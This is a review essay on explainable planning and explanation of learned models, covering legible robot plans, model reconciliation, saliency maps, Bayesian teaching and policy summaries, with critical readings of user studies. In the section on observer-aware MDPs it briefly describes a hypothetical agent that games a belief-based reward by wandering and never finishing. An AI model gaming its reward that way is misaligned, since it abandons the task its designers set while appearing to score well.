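When planning a task, a robot can't assume that people expect its most efficient plan, because they may not know what resources its actions use. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, give the example of a robot that has to darken a room and could lower the blinds, switch off the lights or stand in front of the window. Standing in front of the window may use the least battery power, but people wouldn't expect it.

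The person may also lack facts. For example, her map may show a corridor as open when it is full of rubble. Even with all the facts, she might not find the best plan, since there are 720 orders in which to visit just six places. Chakraborti and colleagues found surprisingly little work on this limit in people's ability to plan. Most planning researchers had assumed that observers plan perfectly, but a more realistic model might assume that they look only a limited number of steps ahead.

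A robot's motion alone may not show what it is doing either. Zhang and colleagues point out that a robot carrying a knife across a room gives a very different impression from one carrying a cup along the same path.

### Following the plan people expect

Explicable planning looks for a plan that is cheap for the robot and close to what the person expects. Zhang and colleagues write this as minimising

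cost of the plan + w × distance from the expected plan

where w sets how much the person's expectations count. With w at zero, the robot simply takes its cheapest plan. The difficulty is the second term, because the expected plan exists only in the person's head.

Zhang and colleagues ask people to label a robot's actions. They assume that people make sense of a plan by working out which part of the task each action serves. In their example, a rover has to put a resource into storage and observe two locations. A person watches one action at a time and labels it as collecting, storing or observing, or leaves it blank if it seems to serve no purpose. The plan's explicability score is the share of its actions that have a label.

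The rover first drives to the resource and loads it, and the person labels both actions "collect". She now expects it to go to the nearby storage area. Instead it drives the other way, which she can still explain as going to observe something. Then it drives straight back, and she leaves that action blank. Three of the four actions have labels, so the score is 0.75.

The third action shows a weakness of the method. It counts as fully explicable because the person found a reason for it afterwards, even though she was expecting something else. Chakraborti and colleagues make the general objection that someone who can name the purpose of each action would not necessarily have expected the plan.

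Zhang and colleagues trained a statistical model on labelled examples to predict how people would label a new plan. A planner can use the predictions to choose among finished plans or to guide its search while building one. In six simulated trials with the rover, guiding the search raised the scores and made plans about 6 percent longer on average.

They then tested the method on a real robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took the robot more effort to lift, but people couldn't tell which ones. In one problem, the least-effort plan left the heavy block in place and stacked two light ones on it, while the explicable plan moved the heavy block too. Thirteen people watched videos of both kinds of plan for eight problems, labelled the actions and rated how comprehensible each plan was from 1 to 10. They found a purpose for 97.3 percent of the actions in the explicable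 plans and 77.8 percent in the least-effort ones. The average ratings were 9.65 and 6.92. Zhang and colleagues had picked test problems in which the least-effort plan was likely to look odd, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks.

The training set contained only 23 different plans, expanded to about 15,000 examples by swapping the names of the blocks, and all of them built three-block towers. The test included towers of up to five blocks, which is encouraging, but stacking blocks has only one purpose to recognise, so the labels were simple.

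The people who watched the explicable plans never learned that some blocks were heavy, so the robot has to keep lifting heavy blocks to match their expectations. Painting the heavy blocks a different colour might have made the easier plan explicable with no further effort.

### Plans whose first steps give away the rest

A person can know the goal, find the plan reasonable and still not know what comes next. If a robot picks up a knife to slice vegetables, the person cooking with it may need to know which vegetable it will slice first. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, built a planner that chooses the whole plan so that its first t actions make the remaining ones easy to guess. They assume that the person expects a noisily rational robot, so the probability that she will guess the rest correctly is:

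exp(−β × cost of the remaining actions) ÷ the sum of the same term over every possible way of finishing

Unlike a simple count of the possible endings, this formula gives cheap endings more weight, since people are more likely to think of them.

Suppose a robot has several places to visit and β is 1. If it starts with a place 2 units away, the two best ways of finishing are 10 and 10.5 units long, and a person who has seen the first visit has a 62 percent chance of guessing the shorter one. If it starts with a different place, 3 units away, the two best ways of finishing are 11 and 14 units long, and the chance rises to 95 percent. The whole trip grows from 12 units to 14, but the person can plan around the robot's route after the first stop.

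The length of the first leg doesn't appear in the formula. If the second starting place were 30 units away and everything after it stayed the same, the score would still be 95 percent. The planner can therefore make a very strange start if the rest then becomes clear.

Adding up every way of finishing takes too long when many places remain, so Fisac and colleagues add up only the few most efficient ones. In 270 random layouts, this shortcut led to the same plan as the full calculation 242 times when t was 1 and 263 times when t was 2. Where the plans differed, the shortcut's plan was on average 99 percent as predictable as the best one.

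The researchers tested the planner online with 200 people, using layouts of five or six targets. People watched a robot visit none, one or two of the targets, then clicked the rest in the order they expected it to follow. One robot took the shortest route, which is the best plan for an observer who has seen nothing yet. The second planned for an observer who had seen one target visited, and the third for an observer who had seen two. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.87 with people's actual success rates across the layouts. People predicted each route best when they saw as many targets as its planner had assumed, although when they saw two, their success did not differ significantly between the robots that planned for one and for two. The layouts favoured the method because the researchers chose ones where the three robots took different routes and the calculated benefit was large.

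People's preferences partly reflected the strange starts. Those who saw two targets had no significant preference between the robot that planned for two and the one that planned for one, and some called the two-target robot's starting points weird or misleading. One person who had seen fewer targets suspected it of trying to trip people up. Nearly everyone who had seen at least one target commented favourably on the robot that planned for one. Fisac and colleagues think a planner should combine several values of t, so that the early steps also make sense, but they didn't test this.

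In a second study, 14 people worked with a real robot that drove to five targets projected on the floor. Each person used a phone to steer a small ball-shaped robot, which had to reach the third, fourth and fifth targets before the larger robot did. They succeeded significantly more often when the larger robot planned for an observer who had seen one target than when it took the shortest route, and 12 of the 14 preferred working with it. This is better evidence than the online study in one respect, because online participants had predicted the shortest route more accurately in some of the four layouts used here.

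### Legible behaviour when actions can fail

So far, each action has had a known outcome. If the robot's wheels may slip or a door may be locked, a fixed sequence of actions isn't enough. Planners then use a Markov decision process (MDP), which specifies the possible states and actions, how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and a reward for each transition. The solution is a policy, which gives an action for every state the robot may reach.

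The best policy for a task may not make the agent's goal clear to an observer. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) illustrates this with an agent whose goal is the golden apple in a field of apples. The most direct path passes close to several other apples, while a legible path stays as far from them as possible.

In *Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments*, Miura and Zilberstein developed techniques for finding legible behaviour when results are uncertain, and for balancing legibility against the ordinary reward. In what researchers now call an observer-aware MDP, the reward depends on what the observer believes as well as on what the agent achieves. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, plus w times the observer's doubt, which is 1 minus the probability she assigns to the true goal. A six-step route leaves her at 50 percent for four steps before the goal becomes obvious,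 while an eight-step route does so for only one. The total penalty is 6 + 2w for the short route and 8 + 0.5w for the long one, so the agent should take the long route when w is above about 1.33.

If the designer rewarded the agent at every step for the observer's confidence, instead of penalising it for her doubt, the agent could gain reward by wandering about after she had understood. With a reward of 2 for each step of full confidence and a penalty of 1 for the step itself, it would do best never to finish.

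Basing the reward on beliefs also makes the problem much larger. In an ordinary MDP, the best action depends only on the current state. In an observer-aware one, it also depends on how the agent got there, because two routes to the same cell may leave the observer with different beliefs. On a grid with 100 cells and four possible moves, an ordinary policy may need only one decision for each cell, but there are more than a million different sequences of ten moves. (Dragan and Srinivasa's formula for arm motion avoids this problem, because it gives the same belief for every route to the same point.)

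In *Guess what I'm doing* (2022), Faria and colleagues criticised earlier methods for either assuming that actions never fail or needing too much computation. Their alternative, PoLMDP, allows for uncertain outcomes while keeping computation manageable, and they report advantages over existing approaches in several simulations. The more recent work on the apple-picking agents also used PoLMDP.

The calculation is harder still if the observer sees only some of what happens. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) includes a maze with three possible goals, where the observer can see the agent only while it crosses one particular row. Once the agent has crossed on the left, the observer is nearly certain that it is going to the left-hand goal, so there is little legibility left to gain. With such small rewards, the solver had trouble finding a proper policy,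 and the researchers had to add another reward. In a second maze, the longer route to the goal has more cells where the observer might see the agent, so taking it can be worthwhile.

Most of these results come from simulated observers, but *Maximizing Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (2021) offers some initial evidence that people interpret such behaviour better.

### Legible plans from off-the-shelf planners

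All these methods need specialised planning software. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, undated, newest citation from 2020) uses existing PDDL planners instead. A planner produces up to 200 different plans for the true goal. The method then translates the plans into the observer's model, scores how clearly each one reveals its goal at each step, and picks the plan with the best score after a penalty for length.

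To score a step, the method uses the planner to find the length of the shortest plan for each candidate goal, and the length of the shortest plan for that goal that includes the actions seen so far. It divides the first length by the second. If two goals each normally take 10 steps, but the shortest plans that include the robot's actions so far take 12 and 20, the ratios are 0.83 and 0.5. The method then turns the ratios into probabilities, giving goals with higher ratios a higher probability.

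Persiani and Hellström illustrate the use of two models with a rescue robot whose commander follows it on a map. The map shows no obstacles, although the robot has detected some. To show which room it is going to, the robot drives over rough ground and keeps away from the other rooms. It uses the commander's map to predict which room she will think it is going to, and its own map to calculate how difficult the journey will be.

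The method is simple to set up but needs a lot of computation. For 200 plans of 17 steps each and four candidate goals, it may have to solve 13,600 small planning problems.

Persiani and Hellström ran it on ten problems in each of nine standard domains. The table shows five of the domains, for an observer who misses nothing. Each figure is a ratio to the optimal plan, so 1 means no change.

| Domain | Legibility, no length penalty | Plan length, no penalty | Legibility, small penalty | Plan length, small penalty |
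|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks world | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |

The robot gains legibility for little extra effort on the campus problems, but on the grid it can gain almost none, however much effort it adds. With a penalty ten times larger, the method chose plans that were hardly longer or more legible than the shortest ones in any domain. Without a penalty, giving the method 200 plans to choose from instead of 50 raised the average gain in legibility from 31 to 54 percent, but it also raised the average increase in length from 36 to 109 percent.

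The very long plans in logistics and blocks world contained loops of actions that raised the legibility score. Persiani and Hellström don't explain why, but their ratio can have this effect. Suppose the true goal takes at least 20 steps and another takes at least 10. If the robot wastes 10 steps doing something and undoing it, the ratio falls to 20/30 for the true goal and 10/20 for the other. The true goal now looks more likely, although the robot has made no progress towards it. The formula for arm motion doesn't have this flaw.

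A person who saw a robot stack and unstack the same blocks would more likely conclude that it was broken. Persiani and Hellström did not test the plans with people, and they leave open whether their score matches human judgement. They simulated observers who miss part of what the robot does. When 80 percent of the details were missing, the gain fell from 3.08 to 1.15 in logistics but rose from 1.00 to 1.16 in intrusion detection. A designer can't assume that results from one task will carry over to another.

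### Telling the person what she is missing

When the plan a person expects is very inefficient or impossible, for instance because rubble blocks the route, the robot has to explain why it chose a different one. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, likened earlier planners' explanations to soliloquies because they justified a plan in terms of the planner's own model, which the listener may not share. They proposed that the robot find the differences between its model and the person's, and tell her the ones that matter. After the explanation, the robot's plan should be the best one in her corrected model too.

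Suppose a robot can take four routes to a store room, and the person has an outdated idea of how long they take.

| Route | Minutes, as the person believes | Minutes for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 12 |
| B | 7 | 11 |
| C | 9 | 9 |
| D | 10 | 20 |

The robot's best route is C, but the person expects A. To find the shortest explanation, the robot can test corrections to her beliefs one at a time, then in pairs, checking each time whether she would expect C. If it tells her only that A takes 12 minutes, she will expect B. If it tells her only about B, she will still expect A. If it tells her about both, she will think C is the fastest. She is also wrong about D, but she already thinks it is slower than C, so the robot can leave that out.

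In a real task, testing each possible explanation means solving the planning problem again. Ten differences between the models give 1,024 possible explanations, although only 56 of them contain two facts or fewer.

The research distinguishes several kinds of explanation, which differ in how much the robot tells the person.

| Explanation | What the robot tells her | In the example |
|---|---|---|
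| Model patch | Every difference between the models | A, B and D are slower than she thinks |
| Plan patch | Only differences that concern the actions in its plan | Nothing, because she is right about C |
| Minimally complete | The smallest set of facts that makes its plan the best | A and B are slower than she thinks |
| Minimally monotonic | The smallest set that will still work whatever true facts she learns later | A and B are slower than she thinks |

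A plan patch shows the person that the plan will work, but may not show that it is the best. Minimally complete and monotonic explanations give the same result here but can differ in other cases. Suppose there is also a bridge that the person doesn't know about, and it is too slow for the robot ever to use. A minimally complete explanation of C leaves the bridge out. If the robot mentions the bridge later, while explaining a different errand, the person may think it would have been quicker than C. To give a monotonic explanation, the robot would have to tell her from the start that the bridge is slow.

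There may also be several smallest explanations. If roadworks and a broken lift would each be enough to rule out A, the search has no basis for choosing between them. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), people prefer some explanations over others that are equivalent in theory.

### When an explanation is worth the time

Explaining takes time, so the robot may do better to take the expected route. If stating a fact takes α minutes, going by C and explaining it takes 9 + 2α minutes, while going by A silently takes 12. Explaining is therefore better when α is below 1.5.

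The robot could also compromise by telling the person only about A and then taking B, which she would now expect. The total would be 11 + α. In this example the compromise is never the best choice, because it beats A only when α is below 1 and beats C only when α is above 2. But if B took the robot 10 minutes instead of 11, the compromise would be best whenever α was between 1 and 2.

The person expects A to take 6 minutes, so a robot that silently takes it will arrive 6 minutes late. It may still have to explain the delay, even though it chose the route she expected. A planner meant to avoid questions altogether should also include that in the sum.

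### What people did with the explanations

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these ideas with people in a paper with the same title, subtitled *An Empirical Study*. Both studies used maps of a building where rubble had blocked some paths after a disaster.

In the first study, people played the robot. They saw the true map, a plan and a teammate's outdated map, and had to mark on the outdated map whatever would convince the teammate that the plan was correct and the best available. Each person did this for 12 plans. The 12 people given no further instructions mostly marked every difference between the maps. Another 10 were asked to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimally complete explanations. So people can give such explanations when they have a reason to be brief, but don't necessarily do so otherwise.

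Participants were more convinced that corrections to the map were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many also wrote comments, and some compared the plan with specific alternatives or added up the costs. This suggests that facts alone may not be enough for people who still have to work out what follows from them.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander. They saw the robot's plan on a map that might be wrong, and had to judge whether it was the best plan or only one that would work. They earned 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They could pass without losing points, or give up 5 points for an explanation, which might be a model patch, a plan patch or a minimally complete explanation. To discourage guessing, the researchers told them they would lose 400 points for accepting a plan that could not work, though the game contained no such plans.

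The great majority of those who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because after a model patch or a minimally complete explanation the right answer was always that the plan was the best. Someone who believed whatever the robot implied would have scored just as well. The results for plan patches are more informative, because on some maps these patches showed only that the plan would work, not that it was the best, and people generally noticed. The study also had no group that judged the same plans without explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations helped.

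People asked for explanations much less often when the plan was the best one on their own map, but they still asked about a third of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that people are imperfect planners who had trouble checking even a plan that matched their map. Some people asked nearly every time and others seldom did, with few in between. A single value of α would therefore suit few people, and the researchers recommend learning each person's value.

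They also compared what the different plans cost the robot.

| Plan | Average number of facts to explain | Average cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Best on the person's map | 0 | 16 |

These averages come from different sets of maps, so they give only a rough guide to when the compromise is the best choice. If they described a single map, it would be best whenever the penalty per fact was between 2 and 7.5 units. A compromise looks far more useful here than in the four-route example.

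Most participants agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. But the robot never proposed a plan that would fail, so the study didn't test whether explanations also help people distrust a bad plan.

### When the robot is wrong about what she thinks

In these experiments, the robot knew exactly which map the person had because the researchers had given it to her. Outside the laboratory, the robot has to guess. Suppose the person with the four routes actually thinks that D takes 8 minutes, not 10. The robot tells her that A and B are slow, and she concludes that it should take D. When it doesn't, she is still puzzled, and the robot can't tell unless she says so.

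One response is to plan for several possible models at once. If the robot isn't sure whether she thinks D takes 8 or 10 minutes, it can include the fact about D in its explanation to be safe. The total for explaining C is then 9 + 3α, which is lower than the total for silently taking A only when α is below 1. The more uncertain the robot is, the longer its explanations become, until it tells her every difference it knows of. It could ask her about D first, but with only one fact in doubt, asking would take about as long as telling her. Asking makes more sense when one answer would settle several doubts, as it might if the robot asked whether she has seen the latest map.

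A robot can also learn what people expect, and Zhang and colleagues used labels for this. A model learned from people's reactions may pick up their limits as planners without anyone having to describe them, but it may still fit a particular person badly.

The commander's expectations will also change as she watches. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) criticises earlier methods for treating expectations as fixed, and uses a Bayesian model to predict how they will shift during the task. In the researchers' experiments, this produced more efficient plans that were still explicable. Some participants in the map study had noticed that watching the robot can also make an explanation unnecessary. If the commander has seen it drive through a corridor that was blocked on her map, she can work out that the corridor is open, and the robot needn't mention it.

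The last response is to let the person ask. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns her question about why the robot did one thing and not another into a new constraint on the planning problem. If she asks why it didn't take A, the planner finds the best plan that uses A and shows her that it takes 12 minutes instead of 9. The robot doesn't have to know what she believed about A. The answer is also short, because it covers only the alternative she had in mind.

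The disadvantage is that she has to realise there is something to ask about, and she may then need to ask about A, then B, then D. Someone who wrongly believes she understands the plan won't ask, and a model of her beliefs would have been most useful in that case.

Reconciling two models also requires facts that both sides can express. A slow route is easy to describe, but Sreedharan and colleagues point out that many systems trained on data develop internal representations that may not translate directly into human vocabulary. Before it can explain a difference between the models, such a system has to translate that difference into terms people understand.

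## Explaining learned models by predicting what the user will conclude

A planner can list the facts behind its plan, but a neural network trained to recognise images has millions of numerical parameters, none of which is a fact that a person could check. Explanations of learned models therefore usually consist of evidence, such as a photograph with the influential parts highlighted, a few training examples or a video of an agent at work. The user has to work out what the evidence implies about the system, and the explanation succeeds only if she is right.

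Few explanation methods include a model of what the user will conclude from an explanation. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, observe that researchers have mostly tried to make explanations faithful to the system, and have often treated "easy to interpret" as meaning "short". A short and faithful explanation can still mislead someone who interprets it differently than its designer intended.

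### How people explain things to each other

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed findings on explanation from philosophy, psychology and other social sciences, and argued that most AI researchers were unaware of them. Three of his conclusions affect how an explainer should be designed.

People's explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why a classifier labelled a photograph "flagpole" usually wants to know why it chose that label instead of the one she expected, such as "barn". Miller calls the expected alternative the foil. *Explainable AI* (2017) points out that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a request for all the causes, because only the differences between the two cases matter. But people often don't state the foil, so the explainer has to guess it. If the person asking had expected "lighthouse", explaining what ruled out "barn"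 would not help her.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different outcome. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) presents such explanations as a good match for Miller's account. The explainer still has to choose which different outcome to describe.

People also rarely expect a complete list of causes, and they select a few in a biased way. An explainer therefore has to predict what a particular person will find relevant and leave out most of what it could mention. The most probable explanation may not be the best one for that person. A statistical generalisation, such as "most photographs with this texture show flagpoles", is also unsatisfying unless the explainer gives an underlying cause.

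Explanations are social in that the explainer adapts them to what it thinks the other person already believes, which requires an observer model. Model reconciliation adapts explanations this way for planners, whose knowledge consists of separate facts.

Miller's review describes how people explain things and what they find satisfying. It doesn't establish that people will be better able to predict a machine that explains itself in the same way. To find that out, researchers have to model the user's conclusions and then check them.

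### How people read a highlighted image

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier's decision. Yang, Folke and Shafto propose that people interpret one in two steps. Before seeing the map, the user assumes that the classifier will choose the label she would choose herself. She then compares the map with the one she would have drawn to justify each label, and moves towards the label whose imagined map is more similar:

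P(label | map) ∝ P(label) × exp(−k × (1 − similarity))

Here k sets how fast her belief falls as the maps become less alike. The formula has the same form as the one used in inverse planning, with dissimilarity in place of wasted effort.

Suppose a photograph shows a toaster and a quill, and the user thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the classifier labelled it "toaster". The map has a similarity of 0.3 to the one she would draw for "toaster" and 0.8 to the one she would draw for "quill". If k is 5, the map is about 12 (e^2.5) times as likely if the label was "quill" as if it was "toaster". Her belief in "quill" rises from 20 to 75 percent.

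Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs. A standard classifier had labelled 30 of them correctly and 59 wrongly. People saw the true label and one alternative, and guessed which the classifier had chosen. The analysis included 41 people who saw only the photographs and 46 who also saw saliency maps. Other participants circled the regions they thought mattered for each label, and the researchers used the average of these drawings as the map a person would expect.

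Without a saliency map, people guessed 73 percent of the time that the classifier was right, although it was right on only a third of the photographs. The maps made their guesses about 14 percentage points more accurate when the classifier was wrong, and about 3 points less accurate when it was right. On 33 of the 89 photographs, people did worse with the map than without it.

The theory's predictions of how accurate people would be on each photograph had a correlation of 0.86 with their actual accuracy. This overstates the theory's success, because the first term in the formula came from real guesses about the same photographs. People who expect the classifier to be right will do well when it is right and badly when it is wrong, which is enough to produce a high correlation even if the theory doesn't explain how they read the map. A better test is to compare the full theory with people's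 initial expectations alone. The full theory predicted their answers significantly better (p = 0.006), so the second term did improve the predictions.

The average drawings may also represent some people poorly. The researchers excluded 95 of the 160 people who drew regions for the true label because their drawings were far from the consensus. They took this as a sign of inattention, but some of these people may have had different ideas about what mattered.

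Like the formula for legible motion, this one can't represent a user who rejects every candidate. A user might decide that the classifier was relying on irrelevant features, but participants had to choose one of two labels, so the experiment could not detect that reaction.

### Choosing examples that change the user's mind

If a designer can predict what a user will conclude from an explanation, she can search for the explanation that leads to the right conclusion. Bayesian teaching does this. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives the general rule:

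P(show this explanation) ∝ P(user reaches the target conclusion | explanation) × P(explanation)

The last term is how likely the teacher was to choose that explanation before considering the user. Suppose three sets of example photographs are equally likely by this measure, and would lead the user to the target conclusion with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The teacher then shows them 60, 33 and 7 percent of the time. The target conclusion is whatever the system will do, so when the system will make a mistake, a good explanation leads the user to expect that mistake.

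In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) tried this with photographs. They used a modified copy of the classifier as a stand-in for the human learner. For each photograph, the method chose four training images, two from each category, that would make the stand-in agree with the classifier. The same rule produces saliency maps when applied to single pixels instead of whole images.

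In the main comparison, 76 people saw only the photograph and 66 saw the chosen examples with saliency maps. Everyone guessed which of two labels the classifier had picked. The last row of the table is calculated from the first two.

| How often people predicted the classifier correctly | No explanation | Examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| When it was right | 85% | 79% |
| When it was wrong | 33% | 44% |
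| Overall, with two wrong answers for every right one | 50% | 55% |
| Overall, if it had been right 90% of the time | 80% | 75% |

The overall gain depends on how often the classifier fails. If people kept the same success rates, the explanations would make their predictions worse overall for any classifier that was right more than about 64 percent of the time. The explanations might still be worth having, since missing an error can do far more harm than doubting a correct answer.

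Part of the gain also came from general suspicion. People who saw explanations were less likely to expect a correct answer, whether the classifier was about to be right or wrong. But they were somewhat better at telling the two cases apart. They expected a correct answer 23 percentage points more often when the classifier was right than when it was wrong, compared with 18 points without explanations.

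The maps helped people spot the classifier's errors, apparently by showing that it was attending to something irrelevant or ambiguous, but they also made people doubt some correct answers. Adding examples made no significant difference on average. Among people who saw examples, well-chosen ones helped more than random ones when the classifier was right, but not significantly more when it was wrong.

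The stand-in learner had the same limitation. How well it learned from a set of examples predicted how well people would do when the classifier was right, but not when it was wrong. Yang and colleagues take their results as evidence that the method can identify which explanations will help. For explanations that use examples, that evidence covers only the classifier's correct answers, but users most need help with its mistakes.

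### Teaching people what an agent is trying to achieve

Saliency maps and example photographs usually explain one decision at a time. Someone deciding whether to ride in a self-driving car needs to know how it behaves in general, but she can't watch it in every situation. A policy summary shows her a small set of situations and what the car does in each.

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, chose the situations by modelling how a passenger would work out the car's priorities. They described the car's objective as a weighted sum of features, such as its distance from other cars and how sharply it accelerates. The method then picks the set of traffic scenes that maximises

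P(true weights | how the car drives in those scenes)

It adds one scene at a time, choosing the one that raises this probability most. The passenger learns almost nothing from a lane change on an empty road, because a cautious car and an aggressive one would make it the same way. If another car is in the lane, she learns more from whether her car speeds up to merge in front or brakes to merge behind.

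The method chose a single example for a perfect reasoner, which could reject any set of weights for which the observed path was even slightly worse than the best. People can't compare paths that precisely, so the researchers also tried five models of a less exact learner. They tested all the models with 161 people, who watched the chosen examples and then had to pick the car's path from four options in each of six new scenes.

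The best model assumed that people treat a set of weights as possible as long as it would produce a path that looks close to the one they saw. It did significantly better than the perfect-reasoner model (p = 0.025), but the researchers picked it for this comparison because it had scored highest of the five. Most of the others did little better than the perfect reasoner. The best model did not significantly beat a set of eight randomly chosen scenes (p = 0.23).

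None of the models had predicted how people would answer after seeing the car merge in front of others but never behind. These people tended to assume that it always merged in front, and they did worse on scenes where it merged behind than people who had seen no merging at all. Huang and colleagues changed the method so that it also showed every type of manoeuvre once further examples would add little to the modelled belief. This version beat random scenes, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049) and would not be significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons.

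A simple rule requiring variety therefore helped to correct a sophisticated model of the user. But variety alone was not enough, since random scenes that covered every manoeuvre did not do significantly better than ordinary random ones.

### Showing the moments that matter

Another approach is to show the situations in which the agent's choice makes the most difference, without modelling the user's reasoning in detail. Many trained agents estimate a Q-value for each action, which is the total future reward they expect after taking it. HIGHLIGHTS, from Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, scores each situation by

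highest Q-value − lowest Q-value

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) instead used the highest Q-value minus the average. The choice of measure affects which situations a user sees, as in this invented example with four possible moves.

| Situation | Q-values of the moves | Highest minus lowest | Highest minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disastrous move | 100, 95, 95, 10 | 90 | 25 |
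| Only one good move | 100, 40, 40, 40 | 60 | 45 |

HIGHLIGHTS would choose the first situation, and the other rule would choose the second. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their score may make little sense when the agent has many possible actions, because it would never consider the worst one.

The HIGHLIGHTS method ran 50 simulated games of Ms Pac-Man and kept five short clips around the highest-scoring moments. Forty people watched clips of two agents at a time and chose which should play for them, with a small bonus for picking the better one. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. In one comparison, the opening clips misled some people, who saw the best agent take risks early on and concluded that it would soon be caught.

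A second version of the method avoids showing several similar moments. In an experiment with 48 people, the odds of choosing correctly between the two most closely matched agents were 4.2 times as high with this version as with the original.

People could not always tell how much the clips had helped them. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

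The score also relies on the agent's own estimates, so if a badly trained agent fails to recognise a dangerous moment, the summary will omit it. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may rate the same moments as important and behave alike in them, so their summaries look similar even if one agent is much better overall. The paper proposes choosing clips to help people tell the agents apart.

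The critical-states method was tested on the harder question of when a person should take over. In the main study, 60 people supervised two simulated cars. The better one crashed about once every 700 time steps and the worse one about once every 640, but the worse one also failed in some simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. Depending on their group, people saw ten critical states for each car, ten random states, or a minute of continuous driving. They then said how likely they would be to take control in new situations.

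Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse car than from the better one (p = 0.001). But they were also less inclined than the other groups to take control from either car. Huang and colleagues regard this reluctance as a gain in trust, which it is when the car can handle the situation. With the worse car, it could stop a passenger from intervening when the car makes a mistake.

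### When the summary assumes the wrong kind of reasoning

The method that teaches a car's priorities assumes that people infer the agent's objective and then work out what it would do to achieve it. They might use a simpler strategy, for example recalling the most similar situation they have seen and expecting the same action. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compared summaries built for these two ways of reasoning, called inverse reinforcement learning and imitation learning in the paper.

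In simulations, a summary generally worked best when the learner reasoned the way the summary's designer had assumed. On the nine test questions for a simplified HIV treatment task, the simulated learners correctly predicted 67 to 78 percent of the agent's actions from a matching summary and 33 percent from a mismatched one.

The researchers then gave the same summaries to 147 people. In one task, an agent chose drugs according to six blood measurements, with the names disguised. In the other, the agent moved across a grid of coloured tiles. The table shows how often people correctly predicted the agent's actions in situations they had not seen.

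| Task | Summary built for imitation | Summary built for inferring objectives | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug treatment | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 38% | 37% | 20% |

On the treatment task, 78 percent of people described comparing each case with similar ones in the summary, and only one person described working out what the treatment was for. They did significantly better with the imitation summary. On the grid task, 27 percent described inferring an objective, 15 percent described imitation, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. Neither summary was better overall. People who described inferring an objective were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for those who described imitation.

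So there may be no single right model of the user, even for one task. Lage and colleagues suggest that people fall back on imitation when the subject is unfamiliar. If so, a summary for doctors might need different examples from one for patients.

However, people may have done better with the imitation summary on the treatment task simply because they saw more varied cases. That summary showed 12 separate cases, while the other summary showed short sequences of consecutive cases, which were probably more alike.

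Both groups also did much worse than the simulated learners. Some people thought the agent on the grid was heading for the middle of the screen, despite instructions that only the colours mattered. A model that correctly describes how a user reasons can therefore still be wrong about the premises she reasons from.

Recent work takes two directions. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) still chooses demonstrations for a modelled user, and represents the user's beliefs about the agent as probabilities throughout. *From Actions to Words* (2025) replaces the clips with a summary written by a language model, so the user doesn't have to generalise from examples. In its user study, people preferred the written summaries to HIGHLIGHTS clips. However, preference is weak evidence of understanding, and unlike a clip of real behaviour, a written summary can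 make false claims about what the agent does.

### Explanations that make people accept wrong advice

In most of these experiments, people tried to predict what a system would do. In practice, they often have to decide whether to follow its advice, and being able to predict the system doesn't guarantee that they will make that decision well.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and people saw either how it weighed them or only its answer. Those who saw how the simpler model worked were better at predicting its answers, but they didn't follow it more closely when that would have helped them. People who could see how a model worked were also worse at noticing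 and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people advice from a system that was about as accurate as they were. People with the advice did better than people or the system alone, but adding explanations did not increase this gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

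This seems to contradict the photograph experiments, where saliency maps made people more suspicious. The theory of Yang, Folke and Shafto suggests how both could happen. A map that highlights an irrelevant patch of background looks unlike anything the user would have drawn for the correct label, so she begins to expect a mistake. On this account, a fluent reason for a wrong answer is more dangerous, because it may look much like the reason she would have given herself and so make the answer more believable.

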